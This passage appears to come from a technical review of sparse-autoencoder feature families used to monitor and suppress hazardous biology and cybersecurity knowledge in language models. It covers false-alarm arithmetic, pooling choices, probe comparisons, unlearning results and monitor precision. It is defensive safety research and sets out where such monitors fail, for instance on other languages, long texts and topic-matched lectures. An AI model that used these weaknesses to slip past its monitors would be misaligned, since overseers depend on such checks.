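If any one feature is enough to flag a text, a family of 40 features that each fire independently on one in 200 harmless texts would flag 18% of harmless texts. Under the same assumptions, the largest families *CRISP* allows, 130 features for biology and 400 for cybersecurity, would flag 48% and 87%. To hold a family of 40 to a false positive rate of 1%, each feature could fire on only about 0.025% of harmless texts.

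A conjunction is a stricter rule that requires several features to fire on the same text. The table compares the rules for the family of 40, assuming that each feature fires independently on 5% of hazardous texts. The last column keeps each feature's average firing rate on benign texts at 0.5% but drops the assumption that features fire independently on them. In this scenario, 1% of benign texts are lectures on the hazard domain, where each feature has a 30% chance of firing, and the chance is 0.2% on other benign texts.

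| Features that must fire | Hazardous texts flagged | Benign texts flagged, independent features | Benign texts flagged, some lectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87% | 18% | 8.6% |
| At least 2 | 60% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

If the features are independent, requiring three of them nearly eliminates false alarms. When the lectures are included, false alarms level off at about 1%, because the rule flags nearly every lecture and almost nothing else. A virology department would therefore find the monitor useless despite the low overall rate.

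Rules that require several features to fire together also miss more hazardous texts, and this is worse when individual features fail to fire on texts that should activate them. Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of about 0.86 for features in million-feature SAEs. If a rule requires three such features and their failures are independent, all three would fire on only about 64% of the texts that should activate them.

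A conjunction is more promising if its features respond to different things. One might respond to the topic and another to a request for usable steps, in which case a lecture would activate only the first. But this requires a request feature that does not also fire on lectures.

### Sums and averages

A sum or an average also uses how strongly each feature fires. Suppose that each feature's value is on average 0.5 standard deviations higher on hazardous texts than on matched benign ones, and that any two features have a correlation of $\rho$ among texts of the same kind. The average of $n$ such features then separates the two kinds of text by

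$$d_n = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}$$

standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is $\Phi(d_n/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

| Number of features | Separation (AUROC) with $\rho = 0$ | Separation (AUROC) with $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (0.64) | 0.50 (0.64) |
| 10 | 1.58 (0.87) | 0.82 (0.72) |
| 40 | 3.16 (0.99) | 0.89 (0.73) |
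| Unlimited | Unlimited (1.00) | 0.91 (0.74) |

As $n$ grows, the term $(1-\rho)/n$ approaches zero but $\rho$ remains, so averaging removes only the errors that features make independently. With a correlation of 0.3, the separation cannot exceed about 0.91, however many equally weighted features are averaged. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign texts, an average with that separation would catch about 8% of hazardous texts, while an average of 40 independent features would catch about 80%.

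Features in a family are likely to be correlated because they share a topic. A lecture on influenza could activate features for viruses, vaccines and infection at once, and averaging those features cannot distinguish the lecture from a hazardous text that activates the same ones. The values of 0.5 and 0.3 are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for a hazard-domain family.

Sums and averages over a text's tokens have a separate problem with length. A sum grows as a text gets longer, so a long lecture can outscore a short dangerous request. An average dilutes high values in brief passages. A feature that has a value of 10 on 20 tokens of a 2,000-token conversation and zero on the rest averages 0.1, which is lower than the average for a feature that stays at 0.2 throughout.

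### The maximum over a text

Taking each feature's maximum, as the aggregate $S_H$ does, avoids this dilution but gives a long text more chances to exceed the threshold. If each benign token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding it, a 300-token exchange has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm and a 3,000-token exchange has a 3% chance. These are roughly the average lengths of the general and weapons-related exchanges in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), which studies probes that use raw activations to score a conversation as it unfolds.

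He and colleagues attribute many of these probes' false alarms to maximum-like pooling, which lets a few sensitive terms decide the verdict on a harmless biology conversation. More benign training text does not seem to be enough to fix this, because an earlier system they cite already had plenty from the domain and still raised false alarms. Their alternative averages the probe's score over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows:

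$$z = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}_8}\bar{z}_t$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the average score of the window that ends at token $t$, and $\mathcal{T}_8$ contains the eight highest-scoring windows. During training they also penalize uneven scores within benign conversations.

The full method improved the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong baselines. On the chemistry tests, a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false positive rates rose by 1.6 to 7.9 percentage points across three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters. But in a separate breakdown, the new pooling rule alone added only 1 to 2 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this gain was within the variation between training runs.

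The rule may also require less agreement than it seems to, because neighbouring windows overlap. All eight could fall within the same 23 tokens, so a single sentence full of pathogen names might satisfy it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the method still performs worse on professional conversations dense with technical terms, because a long legitimate discussion can look like sustained malicious planning.

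### Learned weights

The ceiling of 0.91 applies when the features are weighted equally. A probe that fits a separate weight to each feature, including negative weights, can exceed it. In an invented example with two features, feature A responds to the topic of pathogens and is also 1 unit higher on hazardous texts, while feature B responds only to the topic. Topic strength varies between texts with a standard deviation of 2, and each feature has its own random error with a standard deviation of 0.5.

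| Score | Separation in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| A + B | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| A − B | 1.41 | 0.84 |

Feature B alone carries no information about hazard, but subtracting it from the score cancels most of the variation that comes from the topic. Adding it makes the score worse. A hazard-domain family could easily lack such a feature. If researchers select features by comparing hazardous texts with a matched retain corpus, they will exclude B because it is equally active on both. A classifier that can choose from all the SAE's features could still use it.

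*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* shows one way to fit the weights. It divides each feature by its typical size on the training texts and then minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(\mathbf{w}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\left(0.9\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_1+0.05\,\|\mathbf{w}\|_2^2\right)$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{a}}_i$ holds the rescaled features of prompt $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one, and $b$ is an offset. The first term penalizes wrong predictions. The second penalizes large weights, and its $\|\mathbf{w}\|_1$ part (the sum of their absolute values) sets many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list for a person to inspect.

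Fitted weights depend on the training examples. If the hazardous and benign examples differ in topic, subtracting the topic doesn't help separate them, and the fit may give it a large positive weight instead.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

The 2024 note from Anthropic is the closest published attempt to apply learned weights in a hazard domain. Bricken and colleagues trained one classifier on SAE features and another on raw activations. To get more precise biology features, they added extra biology text to the SAEs' training data.

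The features did best on unfamiliar forms of text. The researchers translated one set of synthetic prompts into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. With maximum pooling, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on this set, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. In their example from ordinary medicine, a biology student asks about complications after pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier gave a different label when the question was in text-message spelling, while the feature classifier labelled it harmless both times.

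On human-written prompts, the advantage disappeared, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations did slightly better than features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that maximum pooling may overfit to synthetic data, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as the last token does.

They also trained small decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to features. In a simplified example, the tree used one feature for mentions of dangerous pathogens and two for technical questions about handling them, so it could require a topic and an action together, which is the more promising kind of conjunction. The trees were easy to read but less accurate than the weighted classifiers, and the note does not report how they performed on matched lectures or coursework.

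The feature classifier's unreliable shortcut of treating academic style as a sign of harmlessness came from a negative weight on one feature for academic formatting. That feature was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic test sets, mostly harmless ones. When the team removed the feature and retrained, scores fell on most of the synthetic sets but stayed about the same on the human-written prompts, so part of the good performance on synthetic text came from the shortcut. However, the team found the shortcut only because they could look up what a heavily weighted feature responded to.

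Some useful information was also outside the features. A classifier that used only the residual, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, performed about as well as the other classifiers. The team did not investigate why, but suggested that traces of the features might remain in the residual. They asked readers to treat all the results as preliminary and recommended considering raw activations when accuracy matters most.

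### Later comparisons with probes

Later work suggests that the note's baseline was too weak. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, point out that Bricken and colleagues took the maximum of each raw activation over the prompt, just as they did for each feature. This makes sense for a feature, which is supposed to represent a concept, but a single raw activation rarely means anything by itself. A better baseline learns which tokens to use:

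$$s = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}),\qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $\mathbf{v}$ scores the tokens. Training fits both.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification datasets and ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B. Feature probes on the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. With maximum pooling, tested on 60 of the datasets, features beat the last-token baseline on 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use learned pooling. These results don't rule out an advantage in biology, where Anthropic used a specially trained SAE and a dataset that outsiders cannot check, but they make that advantage look more like an exception.

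Anthropic's result on translated prompts does not seem to generalize either. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64, and the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. A hazard feature might have the same gap, so a monitor needs testing in every language users write in.

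Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion for SAEs. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training). They summed each feature over all tokens, set it to 1 if the total exceeded 1 and 0 otherwise, and fitted a weight to each of these binary values. These features generally beat both a probe on the last token and a classifier that counted words. They scored above 0.8 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision with the share of cases detected, averaged over the classes.

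Their features covered the whole text while the competing probe used only the last token, so part of the gain may come from the extra tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues make the same criticism. Summing activations across tokens could also make a hazard monitor sensitive to text length. A feature active at only 0.05 on each of 25 tokens sums to 1.25 and passes the cutoff of 1, so a long lecture would switch on more features than a short one. For toxicity detection, training in English and testing in another language lowered F1 by 15% to 20%.

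In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a test closer to hazard monitoring. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, training on 4,046 examples and testing on 3,850 from other sources with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some of the harmless examples contained a harmful prompt inside a harmless task, such as listing synonyms for its key words.

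An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new sources. Single features did much worse, even on the training data. About 20 features together could fit the training data, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new sources. The team had expected them to lose less, since a few meaningful features should have less room to learn accidental patterns.

One reason may be that SAEs discard relevant information, which no weighting of the features can restore. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on the new sources. Further training the SAE on chat data reduced the drop on new sources to 0.039. Smith and colleagues also consider that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE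 might do poorly.

In a discussion of these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that they do not show whether SAEs decompose activations well, because even a perfect set of features might give no advantage to a classifier that chooses among them automatically. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones the classifier uses. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that such a large gap suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts.

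Marks's version of the test is closer to how researchers build a hazard-domain family, since a person can remove a feature that clearly does not belong. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels seemed. Dropping features with irrelevant labels raised AUROC on new kinds of text by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of their tasks, but much larger losses remained, so misleading features were not the main problem.

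Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, argues that earlier evaluations may underestimate SAEs because they mostly used clean labels and data that changed little between training and testing. That is a fair concern about small academic datasets, but both negative studies included test data that differed from the training data, and Kantamneni and colleagues also deliberately corrupted labels. On current evidence, a developer who only wants accuracy should probably start with a probe on raw activations. Features are more useful for finding out what a classifier has learned. Smith and colleagues, for example, used them to discover that, among their training prompts, only the harmless ones contained questions.

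### How the harmless texts decide the result

Even the near-perfect linear probe may not separate hazard from expertise, because an AUROC depends on the harmless texts in the test. A test with several kinds of harmless text gives a weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind. Suppose that 95% of the harmless texts are off-topic, with an AUROC of 0.99, and that the other 5% are matched benign texts, with an AUROC of 0.65. The overall figure is

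$$0.95\times0.99 + 0.05\times0.65 = 0.973$$

The overall AUROC looks excellent, although the score is not much better than chance at separating hazardous text from ordinary expertise. If its AUROC on matched texts fell to 0.5, the overall AUROC would still be about 0.966, and if it rose to 1.0, the overall AUROC would reach only about 0.991.

The mix can also change which method ranks higher. A score that mostly detects topics might have an AUROC of 0.999 on off-topic texts and 0.60 on matched ones, or 0.979 overall. One that detects usable steps might have 0.97 and 0.85, or 0.964 overall. The topic detector would rank higher on the benchmark, but the other score would be much more useful to a biology department.

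Schwarz's 70 main matched pairs show such a drop in real models, and the original probes flagged most of the harmless requests in those pairs. Fifteen alternative probes, which used other types of classifier trained on the same broad data, flagged at most 21.4% of the matched harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67.1% of the harmful ones.

A more varied training set and better use of correlations gave much stronger results. For three of the models, Schwarz fitted probes on requests from 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. One method, whitening, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot within each class. This helps for much the same reason that subtracting feature B helped in the invented example. Whitening reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs without training on any of them. The experiment also changed the training data, the layer and the pooling,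 so whitening may explain only part of the improvement.

With thresholds from the same collection, whitening and a related method caught 87.1% to 97.1% of the harmful requests in the 70 pairs and flagged 12.9% to 25.7% of the harmless ones. On three further sets of pairs, they caught 56.2% to 90.7% and flagged 5% to 14%. This is probably the best evidence that combining internal signals can separate harmful requests from legitimate work on the same topic, although the probes used raw activations rather than SAE features.

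The pairs were also easier to classify than they seem. A classifier that only counted words did barely better than chance on them when trained on the broad data (AUROC 0.535), but when trained on some of the pairs, it reached 0.955 on the rest. The language models that wrote the pairs had apparently used different words for harmful and legitimate requests, and a probe could also learn this difference.

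### A fair test of a domain aggregate

A fair test would start with matched benign text from real work and study. For biology, this could include virology lectures, exam questions, laboratory safety training and clinical questions about infection. The hazardous and benign texts should have similar lengths and formats, or the combined features might detect those differences instead. A word-counting classifier, trained and tested on the same data, can show how well the texts are matched. If it separates the two groups almost perfectly, the texts probably still differ in ways that have little to do with hazard. Access to real hazardous texts would have to be restricted, so outsiders might see only the results.

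Domain specialists should label the texts by how much usable help they give, without seeing the aggregate's scores. At least two should label each text, because experts often disagree, as the graders for *CyberDualEval* did. Schwarz reviewed all the pairs alone and then used a language model to check them. Its judgments matched 94.2% of the labels on individual requests, which suggests the labels are consistent but, as Schwarz acknowledges, does not replace a second human reviewer.

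The test texts should come from sources that were not used to choose the features, weights or threshold. Tsatsos offers a good model, merging XSTest's 18 prompt types into eight groups so that prompts with the same alarming words stayed together. Each probe was trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, before a final test on prompts from other benchmarks. Separate sources matter for calibration too, since DeLeeuw's divergence score reversed direction when its calibration prompts had a different framing.

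The aggregate should also be compared with strong baselines on the same data, including a probe on raw activations with learned pooling and probably one at other points in the model. In chemistry, He and colleagues found that probes on the output of the model's MLP blocks (the parts that process each token separately) beat probes on the usual choice, the running total that layers pass to one another, by 6.6 to 12 points. A weak result could therefore come from probing the wrong part of the model.

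Finally, studies should report results separately for each domain and give the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate alongside AUROC. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. Each domain needs enough benign texts to measure the false positive rate. Even with no false alarms in 300 independent benign texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 1%, so a test with 300 cybersecurity texts and 20 toxicology texts would leave the false positive rate for toxicology almost unknown.

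## What suppressing a family shows about a model's knowledge

A domain aggregate can separate two kinds of text even if the model never uses those features to answer a question. To test whether the model uses them, researchers suppress a family by holding its features at a low value, then measure what the model can no longer do. If the family carries only hazardous know-how, the model should fail on hazardous questions and keep its ordinary expertise. If it gets worse at both, the features probably carry shared knowledge. If it gets worse at neither, the model may not use the features, or it may hold the same information elsewhere.

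Most of these experiments come from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove selected knowledge from a trained model. The early ones did not measure the model's ordinary expertise in the same field, so they cannot show whether that expertise survived.

### Turning a feature off or pushing it backwards

To suppress feature $i$, researchers choose a value $c$ and edit the activations wherever the feature is active:

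$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - a_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|}$$

Setting $c = 0$ removes the feature's contribution. A negative $c$ pushes the activations in the opposite direction, to a value the feature never takes by itself.

Farrell and colleagues (2024) tried setting features to zero and setting them to negative values. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The model gemma-2b-it met this standard on 172 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. On the question about antibiotic resistance in bats, it still gave the right answer with more than 99% probability when they set the natural selection feature to zero. The answer changed only when they set the feature to around −20, about twice the size of its highest observed activation. Even then, the model answered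 correctly in 5 of the 24 orders.

The model can therefore answer without this feature. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, offers a likely explanation. Pushing hard on a few features can change a model's behaviour even when many features represent a concept, but setting features to zero removes the concept only if researchers have found every feature that represents it.

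Strongly negative values may also simply break the model whenever biology comes up. To check this, Farrell and colleagues still used the selected features to trigger the intervention, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen features. On gemma-2-2b-it, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to the model's predictions on web text, so the biology directions mattered. On gemma-2b-it, random directions worked just as well, so the family may have served mainly to detect biology and trigger a disruption.

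Farrell and colleagues measured side effects on web text and on four of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU: US history, geography, computer science and human aging. They chose subjects unrelated to biology and claimed minimal side effects only for domains other than biology. The model could have lost most of its ordinary biology knowledge without any of these scores changing.

Even on these subjects, suppressing 10 to 20 features had side effects similar to or larger than those of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU fine-tunes a model so that its activations on hazardous text move in a random direction. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model may therefore score low because it keeps picking the same letter, not because it has lost the knowledge.

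*SAEBench* kept the same four subjects. It scores an SAE by how far suppression can lower WMDP biology accuracy while the model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy on the other subjects. SAEs from late layers, such as layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, scored near zero regardless of how many features they had. By that point, the information needed for the answer may already have moved to the last token, as Karvonen and colleagues describe for a spelling task. A failed suppression at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a family carries no knowledge.

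### Suppressing only when the topic comes up

Two later methods had better results by intervening only on certain inputs. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, selected features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on WMDP's hazardous biology text but very rarely on its ordinary biology text. In their most effective version, if any of ten such features exceeds a small threshold, the method sets a different feature, whose label concerns refusal, to −500.

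Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Average accuracy on general subjects fell from 57.1% to 53.5%. RMU left accuracy on the hazardous questions at 31.5% and did not reduce average accuracy on general subjects.

The method edits a refusal feature and leaves the biology features alone, so the result suggests that the family can detect these questions but does not show that it carries the knowledge needed to answer them. When the researchers tried to force out answers with adversarial text, the edited model produced gibberish, which also suggests that the edit disrupted the model. The effect on ordinary biology is unclear. Khoriaty and colleagues list the same four general subjects in their main description and add college biology in a footnote, but they report no separate score for college biology.

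Muhamed and colleagues used a gate based on the whole text. For a text $x$ with $T$ tokens and a family $H$, they calculate the share of tokens on which at least one feature in the family is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i(\mathbf{x}_t)>0 \text{ for some } i\in H\big]$$

They set the threshold so that about 5% of WikiText passages exceed it. When a text exceeds the threshold, the method sets every feature in the family to −500 on every token. The experiments used the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and, again, only questions that the model had answered correctly in every order.

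| Domain | Questions | Still correct with the gate | Still correct after RMU | General subjects with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 522 | 29.6% | 50.0% | 99.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 275 | 26.7% | 88.0% | 99.7% |

The gate probably explains much of the near-perfect score on general subjects. A history question rarely activates biology features, so the model usually answers it without any edit. A question about cells might well open the gate, but the biology experiment didn't test ordinary biology, the subject most at risk. The cybersecurity experiment likewise left out computer science and tested college biology instead.

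The families that Muhamed and colleagues found by searching feature labels also beat RMU, so a model's WMDP score can fall a lot even when the suppressed features are not specific to hazards.

A more encouraging result comes from outside the hazard domains. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Harry Potter books, then tried to suppress its knowledge of the books while preserving what it knew from a fan wiki about them. The score for the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the wiki rose from 35.3 to 37.1. Features can apparently separate two closely related bodies of text, although novels and a wiki also differ in style, which may have made them easier to separate.

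### *CRISP* and ordinary biology

*CRISP* has the strongest evidence that suppression can be selective. It fine-tunes the model, so the change remains in the weights. The training lowers the target features' activations on expert virology abstracts and penalizes any change in activations on general biology abstracts. Unlike the earlier work, *CRISP* reports separate scores for ordinary knowledge in the same broad field. These scores come from high school and college questions on biology for the biological family and on computer science for the cyber family.

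| Model and domain | WMDP accuracy | School and college accuracy | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 68.3% → 30.9% | 76.8% → 74.1% | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, biology | 55.3% → 29.7% | 55.3% → 54.5% | 1.07 → 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 41.0% → 29.4% | 54.0% → 53.0% | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B, cybersecurity | 33.9% → 27.3% | 39.0% → 38.0% | 1.05 → 0.81 |

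Guessing would give 25% accuracy, so the fairest comparison is the share of accuracy above 25% that each model lost. In biology, Llama-3.1-8B lost 86% of its above-chance accuracy on the hazardous questions and 5% on the ordinary ones. If the family had represented biology as a whole, the two losses should have been much closer.

The cybersecurity results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Before suppression, Gemma-2-2B scored only 9 points above chance on the hazardous questions, so it had little knowledge to remove. The computer science scores are all whole percentages, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions and that a one-point drop would be a single question.

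The fluency scores are less favourable. For each domain, Claude Sonnet 4 rated texts that the models wrote from 100 prompts, some on general concepts such as genetics and others on concepts closer to the target, such as infection. Llama-3.1-8B's fluency on the biology prompts fell by 38%. *CRISP* does not report separate scores for the two kinds of prompt, so the damage might be concentrated in text about concepts such as infection. In one published example, though, the edited model continues a sentence about viral replication with a coherent account of how viruses use a host cell.

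### What the result means for separability

*CRISP* protects general biology during training, so the small loss there may partly reflect the training penalty and not a natural separation between the features. But RMU is also designed to preserve ordinary knowledge, and it cut Llama's school and college biology score to 67.8% while reducing hazardous accuracy less than *CRISP* did. Targeting specific features seems to help in biology. The advantage is less clear in cybersecurity, since Llama's computer science score was 55% after RMU and 53% after *CRISP*.

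A bigger problem is that introductory courses have little to do with the target material. A student could correctly answer a school biology exam on photosynthesis, inheritance and the parts of a cell while knowing nothing about how a hospital laboratory identifies a virus. Likewise, a question about sorting algorithms would not show whether a model can still help an administrator find an intruder on a network. Nurses, virologists and security analysts are most likely to notice damage from suppression, and these tests cover little of their work.

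The full MMLU benchmark includes virology and computer security, but *CRISP* reports only an average over all subjects. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the biology family lowered this average by 0.9 points. If the 57 subjects count equally, a 40-point fall in virology alone would lower the average by only 0.7 points. Gemma-2-2B's average did not fall, which is mildly reassuring. Suppressing the cyber family in Llama lowered the average by 2.3 points. Computer science fell by only one point, so the edit must have damaged some other subjects more.

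*CRISP* also treats chance-level accuracy on the WMDP questions as ideal, but some of these questions, such as the one about bats, test ordinary knowledge. A model that scores near chance on the entire test has lost some ordinary expertise, or at least the ability to use it in this format.

*CRISP* is still the best evidence that suppression can distinguish expert virology from introductory biology, but it does not test the harder distinction between dangerous virology and the rest of virology. A better test would suppress the family and then ask questions on vaccine development, diagnosis, laboratory safety and defensive network monitoring that are about as difficult as the hazardous ones. If accuracy on these questions fell by only a few points while accuracy on the hazardous ones fell to chance, the case for separability would be much stronger.

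### A feature is not a capability

Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the mere existence of features for dangerous subjects, because knowing about something is different from being able to do it. They also acknowledge lacking rigorous methods for checking whether features faithfully capture a model's computations. In virology, a model might recognize a passage about a dangerous pathogen, answer an exam question about it, or guide someone through laboratory work. A feature that is active on the passage is direct evidence only that the model recognizes the subject.

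Farrell and colleagues' experiment shows that a capability can survive without a feature, since the model still answered the bat question with the natural selection feature set to zero. Interpretable features can also appear in a model that has no knowledge of the world. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on two versions of Pythia-1B, a small research model, one fully trained and the other with the random weights it had before training. An automated test rated the random model's features only slightly less interpretable than the trained model's.

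Simple classifiers on the random model's activations reached 84% accuracy on tasks such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, compared with 94% for the trained model. The activations preserve information about the input words, which a classifier can use even if the model has learned nothing. A domain aggregate might therefore separate virology from football in a model that knows nothing about either. Karvonen and colleagues warn that they did not design these tests to compare different models, but the result is still a good reason not to infer knowledge from a readable feature label.

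### What a rise between checkpoints would mean

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a biological-hazard aggregate rose from one checkpoint to the next, a developer might worry that the model was learning dangerous biology. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tracked a family of hazard-domain features across checkpoints, so this use of the aggregate is untested.

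The minimum requirement is matched benign text. The developer can run the same hazardous and benign texts through both checkpoints and calculate how much more the aggregate rises on the hazardous ones:

$$E = \big(\bar S^{\,\text{haz}}_{\text{late}} - \bar S^{\,\text{haz}}_{\text{early}}\big) - \big(\bar S^{\,\text{ben}}_{\text{late}} - \bar S^{\,\text{ben}}_{\text{early}}\big)$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average aggregate over a set of texts. The table shows three invented models with the same rise on hazardous text.

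| Model | Hazardous text | Matched benign text | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 → 32 | 16 → 27 | 12 − 11 = 1 |
| B | 20 → 32 | 16 → 17 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| C | 20 → 32 | 16 → 25.6 | 12 − 9.6 = 2.4 |

Model A responds more strongly to biology in general, perhaps because its recent training included more textbooks. If each set has 100 texts and the rise varies between texts with a standard deviation of 8, the 95% margin of error on $E$ is about 2.2, so A's value of 1 could easily be chance.

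In model C, every activation grew by 60% between the two checkpoints. Hazardous text scored 1.25 times as high as benign text at both, so the model distinguishes them no better than before. $E$ still exceeds the margin of error, so the developer should rescale the activations at each checkpoint before comparing them.

Only model B responds much more to hazardous text in particular. It might have learned dangerous procedures, or it might have been trained to refuse harmful requests, which could plausibly have the same effect because the model would need to recognize those requests more reliably. In that case, the aggregate would rise as the model became safer. To tell these explanations apart, the developer would have to test what the model can do at each checkpoint, for example with graded tasks, and separately measure how often it refuses.

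The comparison also requires features that mean the same thing at both checkpoints. If the developer trains a new SAE for each checkpoint, the family will contain different features, and its total may change for that reason alone. Using one SAE for both avoids this but assumes that the model's activations keep roughly the same structure. Muhamed and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B barely changed the direction or size of its activations, which supports using one SAE across a short fine-tuning run. Activations probably change much more early in a model's main training.

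A flat aggregate would not rule out new hazardous knowledge either. In another experiment, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the WMDP biology questions while their method suppressed the selected features. Accuracy stayed near chance for about six passes through the questions and then gradually recovered. They suggest that the model had developed new ways to process the material. Since it was training on the test questions, it may have been memorizing answers instead of learning biology. In either case, its score improved while the method was still suppressing the family, so an aggregate of those features could have missed the improvement.

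## What false positive rates mean for monitoring requests

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how rare hazardous requests are as well as on the false positive rate.

### From error rates to precision

Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $d$ the detection rate (the share of hazardous requests that the monitor flags) and $f$ the false positive rate. A share $d\pi$ of all requests is both hazardous and flagged, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ is harmless but flagged anyway. Precision is therefore

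$$\text{precision} = \frac{d\pi}{d\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose users send a million requests, 10 of them hazardous, and the monitor detects 90% of hazardous requests with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 hazardous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.09%. On a test set split evenly between hazardous and harmless texts, the same monitor would have a precision of 98.9%.

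Catching all ten hazardous requests instead of nine would barely help, because it adds only one correct flag. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one harmless request in 111,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the developer would need to test about 333,000 independent harmless texts without a single false alarm.

The prevalence here is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. With 1,000 hazardous requests per million instead of 10, precision would be about 8%.

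### Who receives the false alarms

An overall false positive rate also hides large differences between users. In this invented example, security professionals send 2% of a million harmless requests.

| Group | Requests | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security professionals | 20,000 | 20% | 4,000 |
| Everyone else | 980,000 | 0.1% | 980 |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 4,980 |

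The monitor's overall false positive rate is 0.5%, but it flags one in five requests from the professionals, who receive 80% of the false alarms. Halving the rate for everyone else would reduce the overall rate only from 0.50% to 0.45%.

The number of flags also changes with the mix of users. If professionals' share of requests grows from 2% to 2.5%, perhaps because a security company has bought subscriptions for its staff, false alarms rise by a fifth, from 4,980 to 5,975, even with no change in misuse.

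### Estimating misuse from the number of flags

A developer might hope to subtract the false alarms and work out how much misuse remains. If $q$ is the share of requests that the monitor flags, then $q = d\pi + f(1-\pi)$, and solving for the prevalence gives

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q-f}{d-f}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works well if the disease is fairly common and the test's error rates are known and stable. Neither condition is likely to hold for a hazard monitor.

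Suppose the two user mixes above occur in consecutive months, and each month also includes 10 hazardous requests, of which the monitor catches 9. The developer measures $f$ as 0.498% in the first month. In the second month the monitor flags 5,984 requests, and the formula with the first month's $f$ gives about 1,100 hazardous requests per million, more than 100 times the true number. If the professionals' share had fallen to 1.5% instead, the estimate would have been about minus 1,100.

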